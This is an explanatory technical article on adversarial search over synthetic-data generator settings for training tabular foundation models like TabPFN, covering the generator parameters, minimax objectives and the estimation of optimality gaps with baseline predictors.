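# Adversarial training over the parameters of a synthetic data generator

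## How models are trained on generated data, and where that leaves weak regions

Adversarial training over the parameters of a synthetic data generator is a method for training a machine-learning model on artificial data. The generator is a program that produces labelled examples. Its parameters, such as the number of columns in a table or the camera angle in a rendered picture of a face, control what kind of examples it produces. A search procedure, called the adversary, looks for settings on which the model does worse than it could. The model then trains on data from those settings, and the search begins again.

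Much of the work on the method concerns tables. A tabular foundation model is a network trained in advance on a very large number of tables, usually artificial ones, so that it can predict the labels in a new table without being trained on it. For decades the default tool for such predictions was gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on one tabular foundation model, these models have displaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks. However, *OmniTabBench* (2026), a large comparison of the two families, found no dominant winner across datasets.

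Networks pretrained on generated tables do worse than other predictors on some kinds of table. In *Robust Tabular Foundation Models*, Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2025) tested one such network, TabPFN v2, on a dataset of eye movements. It scored an AUC of 0.650, against 0.701 for CatBoost, a boosted-tree program. (AUC measures how well a model ranks cases; guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.) They also searched a generator's settings for the kind of artificial table on which TabPFN fell furthest behind the best of several standard predictors, including boosted trees. The first search ended at tables with about five columns, 90% of them categorical (holding categories such as colours rather than quantities), 40% of the values missing, and eight classes to tell apart. Peroni and colleagues attribute such weaknesses to pretraining, which draws tables from a fixed distribution, so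 the network trains on few tables of the rarer kinds. That is a reasonable guess for both the eye-movement data and the tables found by the search, but they did not count how often TabPFN's pretraining had produced tables of either kind.

### Settings, generator and table

The method has three levels that are easy to confuse: settings, generators and datasets. The settings, θ, are a list of numbers and choices. In their experiments, Peroni and colleagues use ten, including the mean number of columns (from 2 to 200), the mean share of categorical columns and the mean share of missing values. The settings define a distribution, p(Φ; θ), over the space Φ of all possible generators, and a single generator, φ, is one random draw from it. If the mean categorical share is 0.9, one draw may have a share of 0.84 and the next 0.97, and each has its own random rule that links the columns to the label.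 Each generator can produce any number of datasets, D, which are tables with different rows that follow the same rule. Changing θ changes which kinds of rules and columns are likely to appear.

For tables, φ is usually a structural causal model: a set of equations in which each variable depends on some of the others plus random noise, with no loops, so that a program can compute the variables in order. A toy version has three equations:

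$$z_1 = \varepsilon_1, \qquad z_2 = \tanh(2z_1) + \varepsilon_2, \qquad z_3 = z_1 - z_2 + \varepsilon_3$$

To make one row, the program draws the three noise terms ε and computes z₁, z₂ and z₃. It might then keep z₁ as a numerical column, divide z₂ into four bins to make a categorical column, and set the label by whether z₃ is above zero. Repeating this 500 times gives a table of 500 rows. Real generators are larger. Peroni and colleagues use a small neural network with random weights, treat each neuron as a variable, and take the columns and the label from some of them. Other generators build their equations from decision trees.

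Researchers have applied adversarial training at different levels. Peroni and colleagues use the adversary to choose θ. In *Zero-shot Meta-learning for Tabular Prediction Tasks with Adversarially Pre-trained Transformer*, Wu and Bergman (2025) start from random generators and adjust their weights, which changes φ directly.

### How the network learns and predicts

TabPFN is a prior-data fitted network, which means it is trained on data drawn from a prior, here a distribution of generators. As Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022) describe in *TabPFN*, each pretraining step starts by drawing a generator φ from the prior and then a table from φ. The network receives the table with the labels of some rows hidden, and outputs a probability for each possible label of those rows. An optimiser compares these probabilities with the true labels and adjusts the network's weights. Pretraining happens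 once, over what may be millions of tables.

After training, the network's weights stay fixed. To predict which loan applicants will default, for example, a user gives the network the new applications together with a table of past loans, each labelled by whether it ended in default. The network returns a probability for each new application in a single pass. This is called in-context prediction. The network takes the labelled rows as part of its input, whereas a conventional method would fit a new model to them.

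The calculation that the network learns to approximate comes from Bayesian statistics. Given labelled rows D and a new row x, the ideal prediction averages over every generator that might have produced the table:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \phi)\, p(\phi \mid D)\, d\phi$$

The weight p(φ | D) depends on how well φ fits the labelled rows and how common φ was in the prior. If a table follows a rare rule, even an exact calculation would favour more common rules until the labelled rows ruled them out. The network also only approximates this calculation, and few of its training tables help it learn the approximation for rare rules. Training on more tables of this kind addresses both problems because it makes the rule more common in the prior and gives the network more examples to learn from.

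Pretraining measures error by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true label, averaged over rows. A probability of 0.9 on the right answer costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. For a network with weights W, which gives label y the probability g_W(y | x, D), the loss on a generator φ is

$$L(W;\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log g_W(y \mid x, D)\right]$$

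where the average runs over tables and hidden rows from φ.

Unlike cross-entropy, AUC depends only on the order of the model's scores. This usual benchmark score is the chance that the model scores a random row from the positive class above a random row from the negative class. With more than two classes, a common version averages this over pairs of classes. A model that gives every positive row a 0.51 probability of being positive and every negative row 0.49 has a perfect AUC of 1, yet its cross-entropy is 0.67, barely better than the 0.69 it would get by giving every row 0.5. Peroni and colleagues search and train with cross-entropy but report their benchmark results in AUC, so an improvement in cross-entropy may not fully show up in those results.

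### How much the choice of tables matters

The clearest evidence that generated tables shape the finished model comes from *Shaping the Prior* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026), which varied only the generator. Bouadi and colleagues trained the same small network with the same optimiser on 40,000 tables from each generator. On 21 real datasets from TabArena, a public benchmark, the mean AUC was 0.576 with the original TabPFN generator, 0.791 with the generator from a later model, TabICLv2, and 0.834 with the best of their own, which combines several kinds of equation within one table. The scale was tiny, and the differences might well shrink with full pretraining. Their most elaborate generator, which added missing values, misleading columns and a schedule from easy to hard, reached only 0.819. They attribute this to the fixed budget, since each easy table early in the schedule takes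 the place of a harder one. An adversary is one way to choose which tables to favour within a fixed budget.

In *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior*, Zhao, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well existing generators cover real data. They described every table by 21 numbers, such as the share of missing cells and the imbalance of the classes. They counted a real dataset as covered if it lay closer to some artificial table than that table's fifth-nearest artificial neighbour did. Of the four generators they studied, TabICLv2's covered the most, at 57.9% of TabArena's 38 classification datasets. The exact figure means little, because it varies between 37% and 84% as the number of neighbours in the definition goes from 1 to 20. It is more certain that none of the four generators produces missing values, which are common in real tables.

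The data of Zhao and colleagues only loosely support the idea that a model is weak wherever its generator rarely produces data. Models with wider coverage tended to rank better, but mainly because TabICLv2 came first in both coverage and rank. Once the researchers subtracted each model's average coverage, the coverage of a particular dataset mostly stopped predicting which model would do well on it. Networks can generalise to kinds of table they have rarely been trained on, and they can fail on common ones. Anyone looking for weak regions therefore has to test the model's performance directly, because counting the pretraining tables will not find them.

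Some kinds of table lie outside the generator's range. In *RAD-TFM*, a later version of their method, Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2026) tried 64 tables of currency prices, in which the order of the days matters. Their generators did not model time and covered none of these tables. Extra training on generated data helped only after they added a generator with time structure.

### The average and the worst case

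Ordinary pretraining minimises the average loss under settings θ₀ that the makers fix in advance:

$$\min_W \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim p(\Phi;\theta_0)}\left[L(W;\phi)\right]$$

Minimax training puts an adversary inside the problem. For any weights W, the adversary picks from the allowed settings Θ those with the highest loss, and the training looks for the weights that make this highest loss as low as possible:

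$$\min_W \; \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim p(\Phi;\theta)}\left[L(W;\phi)\right]$$

A made-up example shows how the two can conflict. Suppose pretraining tables fall into three regions, where each region is a set of neighbouring settings and the data they produce. All the tables have two equally common classes, and the lowest loss any predictor could reach is 0.25 in every region.

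| Region | Share of pretraining tables | Loss of model 1 | Loss of model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: numerical columns | 90% | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| B: mixed columns | 8% | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| C: categorical columns, many missing values | 2% | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Weighted average | | 0.316 | 0.340 |
| Worst region | | 0.69 | 0.45 |

Model 1 has the lower average loss, so ordinary pretraining would select it, even though it is no better than chance in region C. Training also puts little pressure on it to improve there, because cutting the loss in region C from 0.69 to 0.30 would lower the average by about 0.008, the same as a cut of 0.009 in region A. Model 2 is better under the minimax objective.

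The better choice depends on who uses the model. If real tables came in the same proportions as the pretraining tables, model 2 would do slightly worse for 98% of users. But the 2% in the example is only how often the generator produced tables from region C, and a hospital whose records all look like region C gets nothing from model 1. The argument for the worst-case objective is strongest when nobody knows the real proportions.

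Something similar happens with real models. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model, without any tuning, beat the previous best on two large benchmarks. *Seldon TFM family* (Neuralk-AI Research Team, 2026) tested the same model on an artificial table whose label flips rapidly as one column increases. The model got 50.0% of the labels right, compared with 91.7% for Neuralk-AI's own model, Seldon, and 94.5% for the best possible predictor. The cause may be the model's architecture rather than a lack of suitable training tables, because Seldon's network also encodes each cell with wave-like functions that suit this pattern. If so, training on more tables of this kind might help little.

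Peroni and colleagues make two changes to the plain minimax objective. They subtract from the loss an estimate of the lowest loss that any predictor could reach, so that the adversary does not pick tables full of noise. They also make the adversary spread its choice over many settings, because the model might otherwise overfit to a single region.

The adversary here looks for kinds of tables that are hard for the model. The generator still produces every row in the usual way and labels it by its own rule. The word "adversarial" more often refers to attacks that slightly alter a single input, for instance by changing a few pixels of a photograph until a classifier mistakes a panda for a gibbon.

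Researchers have also used this idea to test face-recognition systems, with a renderer whose settings include pose and lighting, and to train agents in simulated environments, where the settings control features such as the layout of a maze.

In outline, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose which generator parameters the adversary may change, and within what ranges.
2. Decide how to measure weakness, so that hard tables do not count as weaknesses merely for being hard.
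3. Freeze the model and search the settings, generating a few tables at each one and measuring the model's weakness on them.
4. Turn the results into a distribution that gives more weight to settings where the model is weaker.
5. Train the model for a while on tables from that distribution.
6. Repeat the search on the updated model, whose weak regions may have moved, and train again.
7. Judge the final model on real data that the generator did not produce.

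## Choosing which generator parameters the adversary may change

The choice of parameters and their ranges limits which weaknesses the adversary can find. If every generated table has 20 columns, for example, no search will reveal that the model fails on tables with 200.

### The parameters in RTFM and RAD-TFM

The first version of Peroni and colleagues' method, RTFM, has ten parameters, and the second, RAD-TFM, adds six. Some describe the random neural network that generates the tables, which is separate from the tabular foundation model being trained. Others describe the finished table.

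In the table below, the spread is the standard deviation of the values the program draws around a chosen setting. For parameters with named options, ε is the probability of switching to a different option.

| Parameter | Version | Allowed values | Spread or ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer (width) | both | 3 to 256 | 10 |
| Layers (depth) | both | 1 to 12 | 1 |
| Inputs to the network | both | 1 to 15 | 1 |
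| Activation function | both | ReLU, ELU, tanh, identity | ε = 0.3 |
| Distribution of the inputs | both | exponential, uniform, normal | ε = 0.3 |
| Columns (features) | both | 2 to 200 | a quarter of the setting |
| Classes | both | 2 to 10 | 1 |
| Share of categorical columns | both | 0 to 1 | 0.1 |
| Share of those with ordered categories | both | 0 to 1 | 0.1 |
| Share of missing values | both | 0 to 1 | 0.1 |
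| Categories per categorical column | RAD-TFM | 2 to 120 | 2 |
| Type of missingness | RAD-TFM | completely random, feature-wise, self-masking | ε = 0.3 |
| Class balance | RAD-TFM | 0.1 to 10 (higher is more even) | 1.5 |
| Noise added to each neuron | RAD-TFM | 0 to 1 | 0.1 |
| Sparsity of the network | RAD-TFM | 0 to 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Scaling of the weights | RAD-TFM | none, small, large | ε = 0.3 |

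The figures for the first ten parameters come from RTFM. RAD-TFM changes a few of them and multiplies every spread by the same factor, which is assumed to be 1 in the last six rows.

The network parameters control how complicated the table's rule is. The inputs are random numbers, and each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before and applies the activation function. The identity function leaves the sum unchanged, so every variable is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. Tanh flattens large sums towards −1 or 1, which produces curved relationships, and adding layers makes these relationships more complicated. Higher sparsity removes more connections between neurons, so each variable depends on fewer others.

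One of the table parameters is the type of missingness. RTFM deletes values completely at random. RAD-TFM also allows self-masking, where the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, as when people with high incomes leave the income question blank.

Developers who do not use an adversary vary much the same parameters. *TabFM* (2026), which describes a tabular foundation model from Google, randomises table shape, the share of categorical columns, missing entries, label noise and class balance to keep the evaluation tables within the range of the pretraining data.

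### From a setting to a generator

Each numerical setting is the centre of a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve cut off at the ends of the allowed range. For every new generator, the program draws a value from this curve and rounds it if the parameter must be a whole number. With a setting of 40 columns and a standard deviation of 10, about two-thirds of the tables have between 30 and 50 columns.

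Peroni and colleagues describe these settings as means, but when a setting is near the end of its range, the cut-off moves the true mean away from it. If the setting for missing values is 0, the cut-off removes the left half of the distribution, and the average table still has about 8% of its values missing. The shift is larger for the width of the network. With a spread of 10 and a lower limit of 3, raising the setting from 5 to 10 neurons raises the average only from about 12 to about 14.

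For parameters with named options, the program follows an ε-greedy rule. It keeps the chosen option with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the others at random. With ε = 0.3 and tanh as the chosen option, 70% of the generators use tanh and 10% use each of the other three functions.

Because of these draws, the adversary measures the model's average weakness over similar generators. This keeps it from focusing on a single odd network, but it also makes narrow weaknesses look smaller. If the model failed only on tanh networks, it would not fail on three in ten of the generators at the tanh setting.

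### Simplifications and what they cost

Even a coarse grid contains too many settings to try them all. Suppose the adversary can choose among five network sizes, four activation functions and three input distributions, and among five values each for the number of columns, the number of classes and the three shares in RTFM. The number of combinations is

$$5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 5^5 = 187{,}500.$$

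To test one setting, Peroni and colleagues generate 20 tables and fit seven standard predictors to each, which takes seconds on 140 processor cores. At five seconds per setting, testing the whole grid would take almost 11 days, and they repeat the search after every period of training. RAD-TFM's six extra parameters, with five values or three options each, would raise the count to about a billion settings and the time to 167 years. In practice, Peroni and colleagues try 100 settings per search.

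The search also shrinks the space by restricting each numerical parameter to a list of values, such as 0, 0.1, ..., 1 for a share. This loses little where the draws around neighbouring values overlap, as they do for shares with a spread of 0.1.

A simplification with a larger drawback ties the width, depth and number of inputs of the random network together. RTFM allows only five combinations, which range from 5 neurons per layer, 3 layers and 2 inputs to 128 neurons per layer, 12 layers and 13 inputs. Five independent values for each would give 125 combinations. The adversary cannot choose a wide, shallow network or a narrow, deep one, so it cannot find weaknesses specific to those shapes.

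The size of the network also limits the number of columns, because the columns come from its neurons. Peroni and colleagues list the worst setting from each of 29 searches. Sixteen of these settings use the smallest network, and all sixteen have five or six columns. Since the search could not choose a smaller network, the model may have even weaker results at sizes that were not tested.

Other limits exclude whole kinds of table. RAD-TFM gives every generated training table the same number of rows, which keeps training stable. The adversary therefore cannot expose any weakness a model has with very few or very many labelled rows. *TabFM*, by contrast, increases the number of labelled rows from 2,048 to 16,384 during pretraining.

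The upper limit of 200 columns matters for genomics, where most of the real datasets in the RAD-TFM experiments have 500 columns. The originals have around 10,000, from which Peroni and colleagues kept a random 500. In the first round, the setting with the highest weight for genomics had exactly 200 columns, so the adversary might well have gone higher if the limit had allowed it.

### What makes a good parameter

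Researchers choose parameters largely by judgement. Qu and colleagues developed the generator for TabICLv2 mostly without experimental feedback, because testing its components one at a time was impractical and risked overfitting to the validation datasets. The choice still mattered, since the same network did substantially worse when they pretrained it with the previous version's generator.

A useful parameter changes something that varies among real datasets, such as the number or type of columns. When Peroni and colleagues fitted the range of settings to real data from different fields, the top setting for healthcare had five columns, each with two categories, and a noise level of 0.5. The top setting for engineering had 65 numerical columns and a noise level of 0.01.

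The distribution of values within each column is a less obvious candidate. Zhao and colleagues compared the real datasets that existing generators fail to cover with the nearest synthetic tables. In 12 of 14 comparisons, differences in the distributions within columns, such as skew or tail length, accounted for the largest share of the distance. They did not study the generators in RTFM and RAD-TFM, but neither generator has a parameter that sets skew or tails, so the adversary can influence them only indirectly, for instance through the input distribution and the activation function.

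Whether such a parameter helps depends on what else the generator varies. Bouadi and colleagues took tables from fairly simple generators, reshaped the columns, and added missing values and label noise. A small network scored a mean AUC of 0.832 on real datasets when trained on the altered tables and 0.788 when trained on the unaltered ones. When they also included generators that mix several kinds of equation, the same alterations gave no improvement (0.832 without them and 0.830 with them).

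The labels must also stay correct and learnable across the whole range. Labels from a structural causal model are correct by construction, but the columns may carry no information about them. For example, nearly every cell is empty at the top of RTFM's range for missing values. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a report on another tabular foundation model, describes two safeguards against unlearnable tables. The program checks that the columns and the label share a common cause in the generator, and it rejects any table on which an ensemble of randomised decision trees cannot reliably beat a constant guess. The second check may also discard tables whose rule a different kind of predictor could learn.

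Some parameters are useful at a fixed level but unsafe for an adversary to control. Bouadi and colleagues generate some tables with a column that closely tracks the label in the labelled rows, then becomes less informative or reverses its meaning in the rows to be predicted. Moderate use of this and other mismatches between the two sets of rows improved their network. An adversary with full control could make the reversal strong enough to mislead any predictor that learns from the labelled rows, so the model's errors on those tables would not indicate a weakness specific to that model.

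It also helps if a person can understand the region that the search finds. A hospital can use a description like "five binary columns and a lot of noise" to judge whether its own records might be affected, and a developer can use it to decide what data to collect. They would learn very little from "tanh activation with sparsity 0.9", yet this combination had the highest weight for three of the six benchmarks in the RAD-TFM experiments. Peroni and colleagues acknowledge that they could not easily interpret such parameters or predict how a change would alter the tables. An opaque parameter can still improve training, because the model trains only on the tables, but it is less useful for explaining where the model fails.

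### What the generator cannot produce

The choice of parameters matters only within the limits of the generator's basic design. Whatever weights $q_i$ the adversary gives to the settings $\theta_i$, the probability of producing a particular generator φ is

$$p_Q(\phi) = \sum_i q_i\, p(\phi;\theta_i).$$

Reweighting the settings can make a rare mechanism common, but if φ has probability zero under every setting, it also has probability zero under every choice of weights.

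Peroni and colleagues met this limit with their 64 datasets of currency prices. OpenML, a public repository of datasets, has one such dataset for the euro and the Danish krone. Each row summarises the prices of one trading day, and the label records whether the average closing price rises the next day. The original generators compute every row from fresh random numbers, so one day's prices don't influence the next day's.

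Coverage was zero, meaning that no artificial table was as close to any of these datasets as real datasets are to one another. The team added a temporal generator in which values persist from row to row. Its parameters set the strength of this persistence, the longest delay and how far ahead the label lies. Adding this generator raised coverage to 0.05, or about three datasets.

| Model | Mean AUC on 64 exchange-rate datasets |
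|---|---|
| TabPFN v2, unchanged | 0.6602 |
| TabPFN v2, trained further on real data | 0.6551 |
| RAD-TFM with the original generators | 0.6597 |
| RAD-TFM with the temporal generator | 0.6652 |

The gain of 0.005 is small, and Peroni and colleagues report no significance test for it. Currencies also tend to move together, so 64 datasets probably amount to fewer than 64 independent tests. The missing time structure may not explain the lack of coverage, because the properties used to compare tables, such as correlations between columns, do not depend on the order of the rows. The original generators may have missed these datasets partly because a day's opening, highest, lowest and closing prices are nearly identical. The formula itself implies that reweighting cannot add a mechanism, and the experiment is a plausible but weak illustration of this.

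Adding a new kind of generator does not always help. Peroni and colleagues also tried generators built from decision trees but left them out of RAD-TFM because they contributed little. They give no figures. The result is somewhat surprising, because results in *Mitra* (Zhang, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) suggest a weakness that an adversary should find. A network trained only on tables from structural causal models had an AUC of 0.751 on tables from one type of tree ensemble, compared with 0.871 for a network trained on such tables.

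On real datasets, however, the network trained on structural causal models did slightly better than the one trained on tree ensembles (0.857 against 0.847). A model can be weak on a kind of artificial table that matters little in practice. Another possible reason is that RAD-TFM starts from a finished model, TabPFN v2, which may already have trained on similar tables. Outsiders cannot check this because TabPFN v2's generator is not public.

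Even a generator with time structure covers only some of the ways time can matter. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) describes a generator whose causal rules change gradually, so a column that predicts the label well in early rows may predict it poorly later. A generator that only carries values over from one row to the next would not produce such tables, so an adversary limited to it could not find out whether the model fails on them.

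## Measuring weakness by optimality gap instead of raw loss

The adversary needs a score to rank the generator settings it tries. The model's raw loss is a flawed score because it is high wherever labels are hard to predict, even if no model could predict them better.

Several parameters in RTFM and RAD-TFM directly change how predictable the labels are. If every cell is missing, a predictor can do no better than give each class its overall frequency. The expected log loss per row is then ln 2 ≈ 0.69 with two equally common classes and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 with ten. An adversary that maximises raw loss would therefore tend towards ten balanced classes, empty cells and as much noise as the limits allow. The model learns little from such tables beyond the class frequencies, and they replace tables from which it could have learned more.

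Even without an adversary, generators produce some unpredictable tables, and developers remove them with filters such as the one in *Xiaomi-TabLDM*. According to *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026), the filter in TabICLv2's generator keeps a table only if 25 shallow randomised trees beat a constant guess in at least 95% of 200 resamplings. Such a filter would not be enough against an adversary, because it removes tables with no detectable signal but keeps those with a weak one. A binary table whose lowest possible loss is 0.65 could pass the filter yet have a higher raw loss than most tables that the model could learn to predict better.

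*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example of how noise can distort a worst-case comparison. One data source always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to choose a single constant prediction for both sources, either 0.3 or 0.6, with squared error as the loss.

| Prediction | Loss on the constant source | Loss on the coin flips | Worst loss | Worst loss above the better prediction |
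|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The prediction 0.6 has the lower worst loss, although it is only slightly better than 0.3 on the coin flips and much worse on the constant source. No prediction can get below 0.25 on the coin flips, and this unavoidable loss determines the result. If we subtract the lower loss in each column from both entries, as Agarwal and Zhang do, 0.3 wins.

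### The lowest possible loss

The optimality gap is the model's loss minus the lowest loss that any predictor could reach on the same data. (Reinforcement learning calls this regret, and work on data reweighting calls it excess loss.) For cross-entropy, the lowest possible loss has an exact formula. Take one row from a generator φ. Let p(y) be the true probability of label y given the row's columns, and q(y) the probability that a predictor assigns to it. The expected loss on the row is

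$$-\sum_y p(y)\ln q(y) \;=\; -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y) \;+\; \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the label, which depends only on the data. The second is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. It cannot be negative, because ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, so

$$\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \;\le\; \sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}-1\right) \;\le\; 0.$$

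The average of the first term over all rows is the conditional entropy, H(Y|X), which is the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows the columns and the rule. This is the lowest expected loss any predictor can have, and a predictor reaches it only by giving the true probabilities.

For example, if a label is positive with probability 0.8, the entropy is 0.500 nats (the unit of entropy when logarithms are natural). A model that predicts 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.592, so its gap is 0.092.

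Peroni and colleagues define the gap at a setting θ as the average over the generators drawn from it:

$$\delta_\theta(W) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim p(\Phi;\theta)}\left[L(W;\phi) - H_\phi(Y\mid X)\right] \;\ge\; 0.$$

Their adversary then looks for settings where δ is large.

A positive gap does not always mean that more training would help. The conditional entropy is the loss of a predictor that is given φ, whereas a tabular foundation model must infer the rule from a limited number of labelled rows. Suppose each generator is a biased coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Even the best possible predictor has an average gap of 0.039 after ten flips and about 0.005 after 100.

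*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) separates these two sources of error for squared loss. The first is the distance between the trained model and the ideal predictor, which training can reduce. The second is the remaining uncertainty about the task, which is the same for every model and shrinks as labelled examples are added. A similar split holds for cross-entropy. Even an adversary given exact values of H(Y|X) could therefore favour complicated rules that no model could infer from the available rows.

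### Estimating the gap with baseline models

For most generators, computing H(Y|X) is impractical. To find the true probability of a label, a program would have to consider every combination of hidden neurons and noise terms that could have produced the visible columns. Peroni and colleagues instead fit several standard predictors, $f_1,\dots,f_e$, to the labelled rows of each generated table, and use the lowest of their losses in place of the entropy:

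$$\hat\delta_\theta(W) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim p(\Phi;\theta)}\left[L(W;\phi) - \min_k L(f_k;\phi)\right].$$

In expectation, this estimate is never larger than the true gap. Every baseline is a predictor, so the inequality above applies to it: $L(f_k;\phi) \ge H_\phi(Y\mid X)$ for every k. The lowest baseline loss is therefore also at least the entropy. Subtracting it from the model's loss leaves no more than subtracting the entropy would, and averaging over generators preserves the inequality. Hence

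$$\hat\delta_\theta(W) \le \delta_\theta(W).$$

If the estimate is positive, so is the true gap. Adding another baseline can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the estimate either stays the same or moves closer to the true gap.

One advantage of the baselines over the exact entropy is that they also have to learn the rule from the labelled rows, so their losses include some of the extra loss caused by limited data. A model that does worse than a baseline on the same rows is more likely to have something to learn than one that only does worse than a predictor with perfect knowledge.

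*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines the predictive V-entropy as the lowest expected log loss that any model in a chosen family V can reach. If V contains everything the baselines could represent, their lowest loss can exceed the true entropy because V contains no good predictor or because the baselines failed to find one from the labelled rows.

A made-up example with three regions shows what each score finds. All values are in nats.

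| Region | Entropy | Model's loss | Best baseline's loss | True gap | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.66 | at least 0.65 | 0.01 | at most 0.01 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.30 | −0.02 |

Raw loss is highest in region A, where the model is within 0.01 of the best possible result. The estimated gap is largest in region B, which is a real weakness. Neither measure is highest in region C, where the model has the most to gain. The estimated gap is low there because the baselines fail too. A negative estimate means only that the model beat these baselines. If someone added a baseline with a loss of 0.22 in region C, the estimate there would rise to 0.28 and C would rank first.

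A case similar to region C occurs in one of the datasets that Peroni and colleagues use to test RAD-TFM. The task is to predict which way a balance tips, given the weight and distance on each side. The columns determine the label, so the conditional entropy is zero. TabPFN v2 had an AUC of 0.986, and the best of five conventional predictors, logistic regression, had 0.941. TabICLv2 scored a perfect 1.000, which reveals a weakness in TabPFN v2 that the comparison with those five does not.

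The settings the adversary chose suggest that the estimate steers it away from unpredictable data. Of the 29 winning settings that Peroni and colleagues list for RTFM, 26 have the lowest value for the missing-values parameter, and only three have ten classes. An adversary that maximised raw loss would probably have pushed both parameters upwards. This evidence is indirect, since Peroni and colleagues report no search on raw loss for comparison.

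### When a lucky baseline creates a false gap

The proof of the lower bound uses expected losses, but the program uses measured ones. For each of 20 tables, it measures every baseline's loss on the test rows and subtracts the lowest from the model's loss, then averages the 20 differences. Some baselines do better by chance on a particular set of test rows than they would on average, and taking the minimum tends to select those baselines. Peroni and colleagues do not discuss this problem, so the analysis that follows is this report's own, based on their pseudocode.

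Let $\hat\ell_k$ be the measured loss of baseline k. The minimum is never above any single $\hat\ell_k$, so its expectation is never above any of theirs:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_k \hat\ell_k\right] \;\le\; \min_k \mathbb{E}\left[\hat\ell_k\right].$$

The left side is usually smaller, and it can fall below the conditional entropy. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) discusses this effect as the "optimizer's curse", in which a choice that minimises a measured loss tends to look better than it is. The estimated gap can therefore be positive even when the true gap is zero.

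To see how large the effect might be, take a table with two equally common classes and columns that carry no information. The model correctly predicts 0.5 for every row, so its loss is 0.6931 and its true gap is zero. Each of seven baselines has picked up some noise from the labelled rows. It predicts 0.55 for a random half of the test rows and 0.45 for the rest, independently of the other baselines. The expected loss of every baseline is 0.6982, so the estimate should be −0.0050. The measured losses give approximately these averages:

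| Test rows per table | Lowest baseline loss | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6846 | +0.0085 |
| 1,000 | 0.6939 | −0.0007 |
| 10,000 | 0.6968 | −0.0037 |

With 100 test rows, the adversary would detect a weakness that does not exist. Using more than 20 tables would not remove the bias, because the program takes the minimum on each table before averaging.

If the bias were the same at every setting, it would do no harm, since the adversary only compares settings. But it is larger where the measured losses are noisier and where several baselines are about equally good. van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, gives an upper limit on the corresponding bias of a maximum. The mirror image for a minimum of M baselines is

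$$\min_k \mathbb{E}[\hat\ell_k] - \mathbb{E}\left[\min_k \hat\ell_k\right] \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{M-1}{M}\sum_k \mathrm{Var}(\hat\ell_k)}.$$

In the example with 100 test rows, the limit is 0.025 and the actual bias is about 0.014. The size of the bias in the real searches is unknown. An error of 0.01 would hardly matter in a region like B, whose true gap is 0.15, but it could change the ranking of settings once training has closed the larger gaps.

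The simplest remedy is a larger test set. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of test rows, so four times as many rows halve the limit. Extra rows are easy to add because the generator can produce as many as needed from the same rule, and the baselines don't have to be refitted.

Another remedy is to choose the baseline on one set of test rows and measure its loss on another. If this procedure chooses baseline k with probability $\pi_k$, the expected value of the subtracted loss is

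$$\sum_k \pi_k L(f_k;\phi) \;\ge\; \min_k L(f_k;\phi) \;\ge\; H_\phi(Y\mid X),$$

which restores the lower bound. The disadvantage is that a noisy choice may pick a poor baseline and hide a real gap. van Hasselt quotes an experiment that shows errors in both directions. A classifier had a true error rate of 50% on an artificial problem. The lowest measured error among its various configurations was 41.7%, while choosing and scoring on separate data gave 54.2%. For most cases of interest, no estimator is free of bias. It is also possible to estimate the bias and add it back, as *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation* (2009) proposes, but van Hasselt notes that the corrected figure is still biased and usually more variable.

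Even if every loss were exact, the model could have a positive gap that training cannot close. The estimate uses whichever method has the lowest loss on each table, which may be logistic regression on one and a random forest on the next. The labelled rows alone do not always show which method that will be, so a model may do worse than the best method on each table even if it is as good as any single predictor could be.

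Averaging each baseline's loss over the 20 tables before taking the minimum would largely avoid this. A positive gap would then mean that a single baseline had beaten the model on average at that setting. The estimate would be smaller and would miss weaknesses that show up only when different baselines win on different tables.

### Choosing the baselines

The best set of baselines contains methods that fail in different cases. Each method has an inductive bias, the set of assumptions it uses to generalise beyond the labelled rows. Logistic regression adds up the weighted effects of the columns, decision trees split the data at thresholds, and neural networks tend to fit smooth curves. Peroni and colleagues name logistic regression, random forests, two boosted-tree programs (CatBoost and XGBoost) and small neural networks as baselines. Later rounds add the model with its original weights as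 another baseline.

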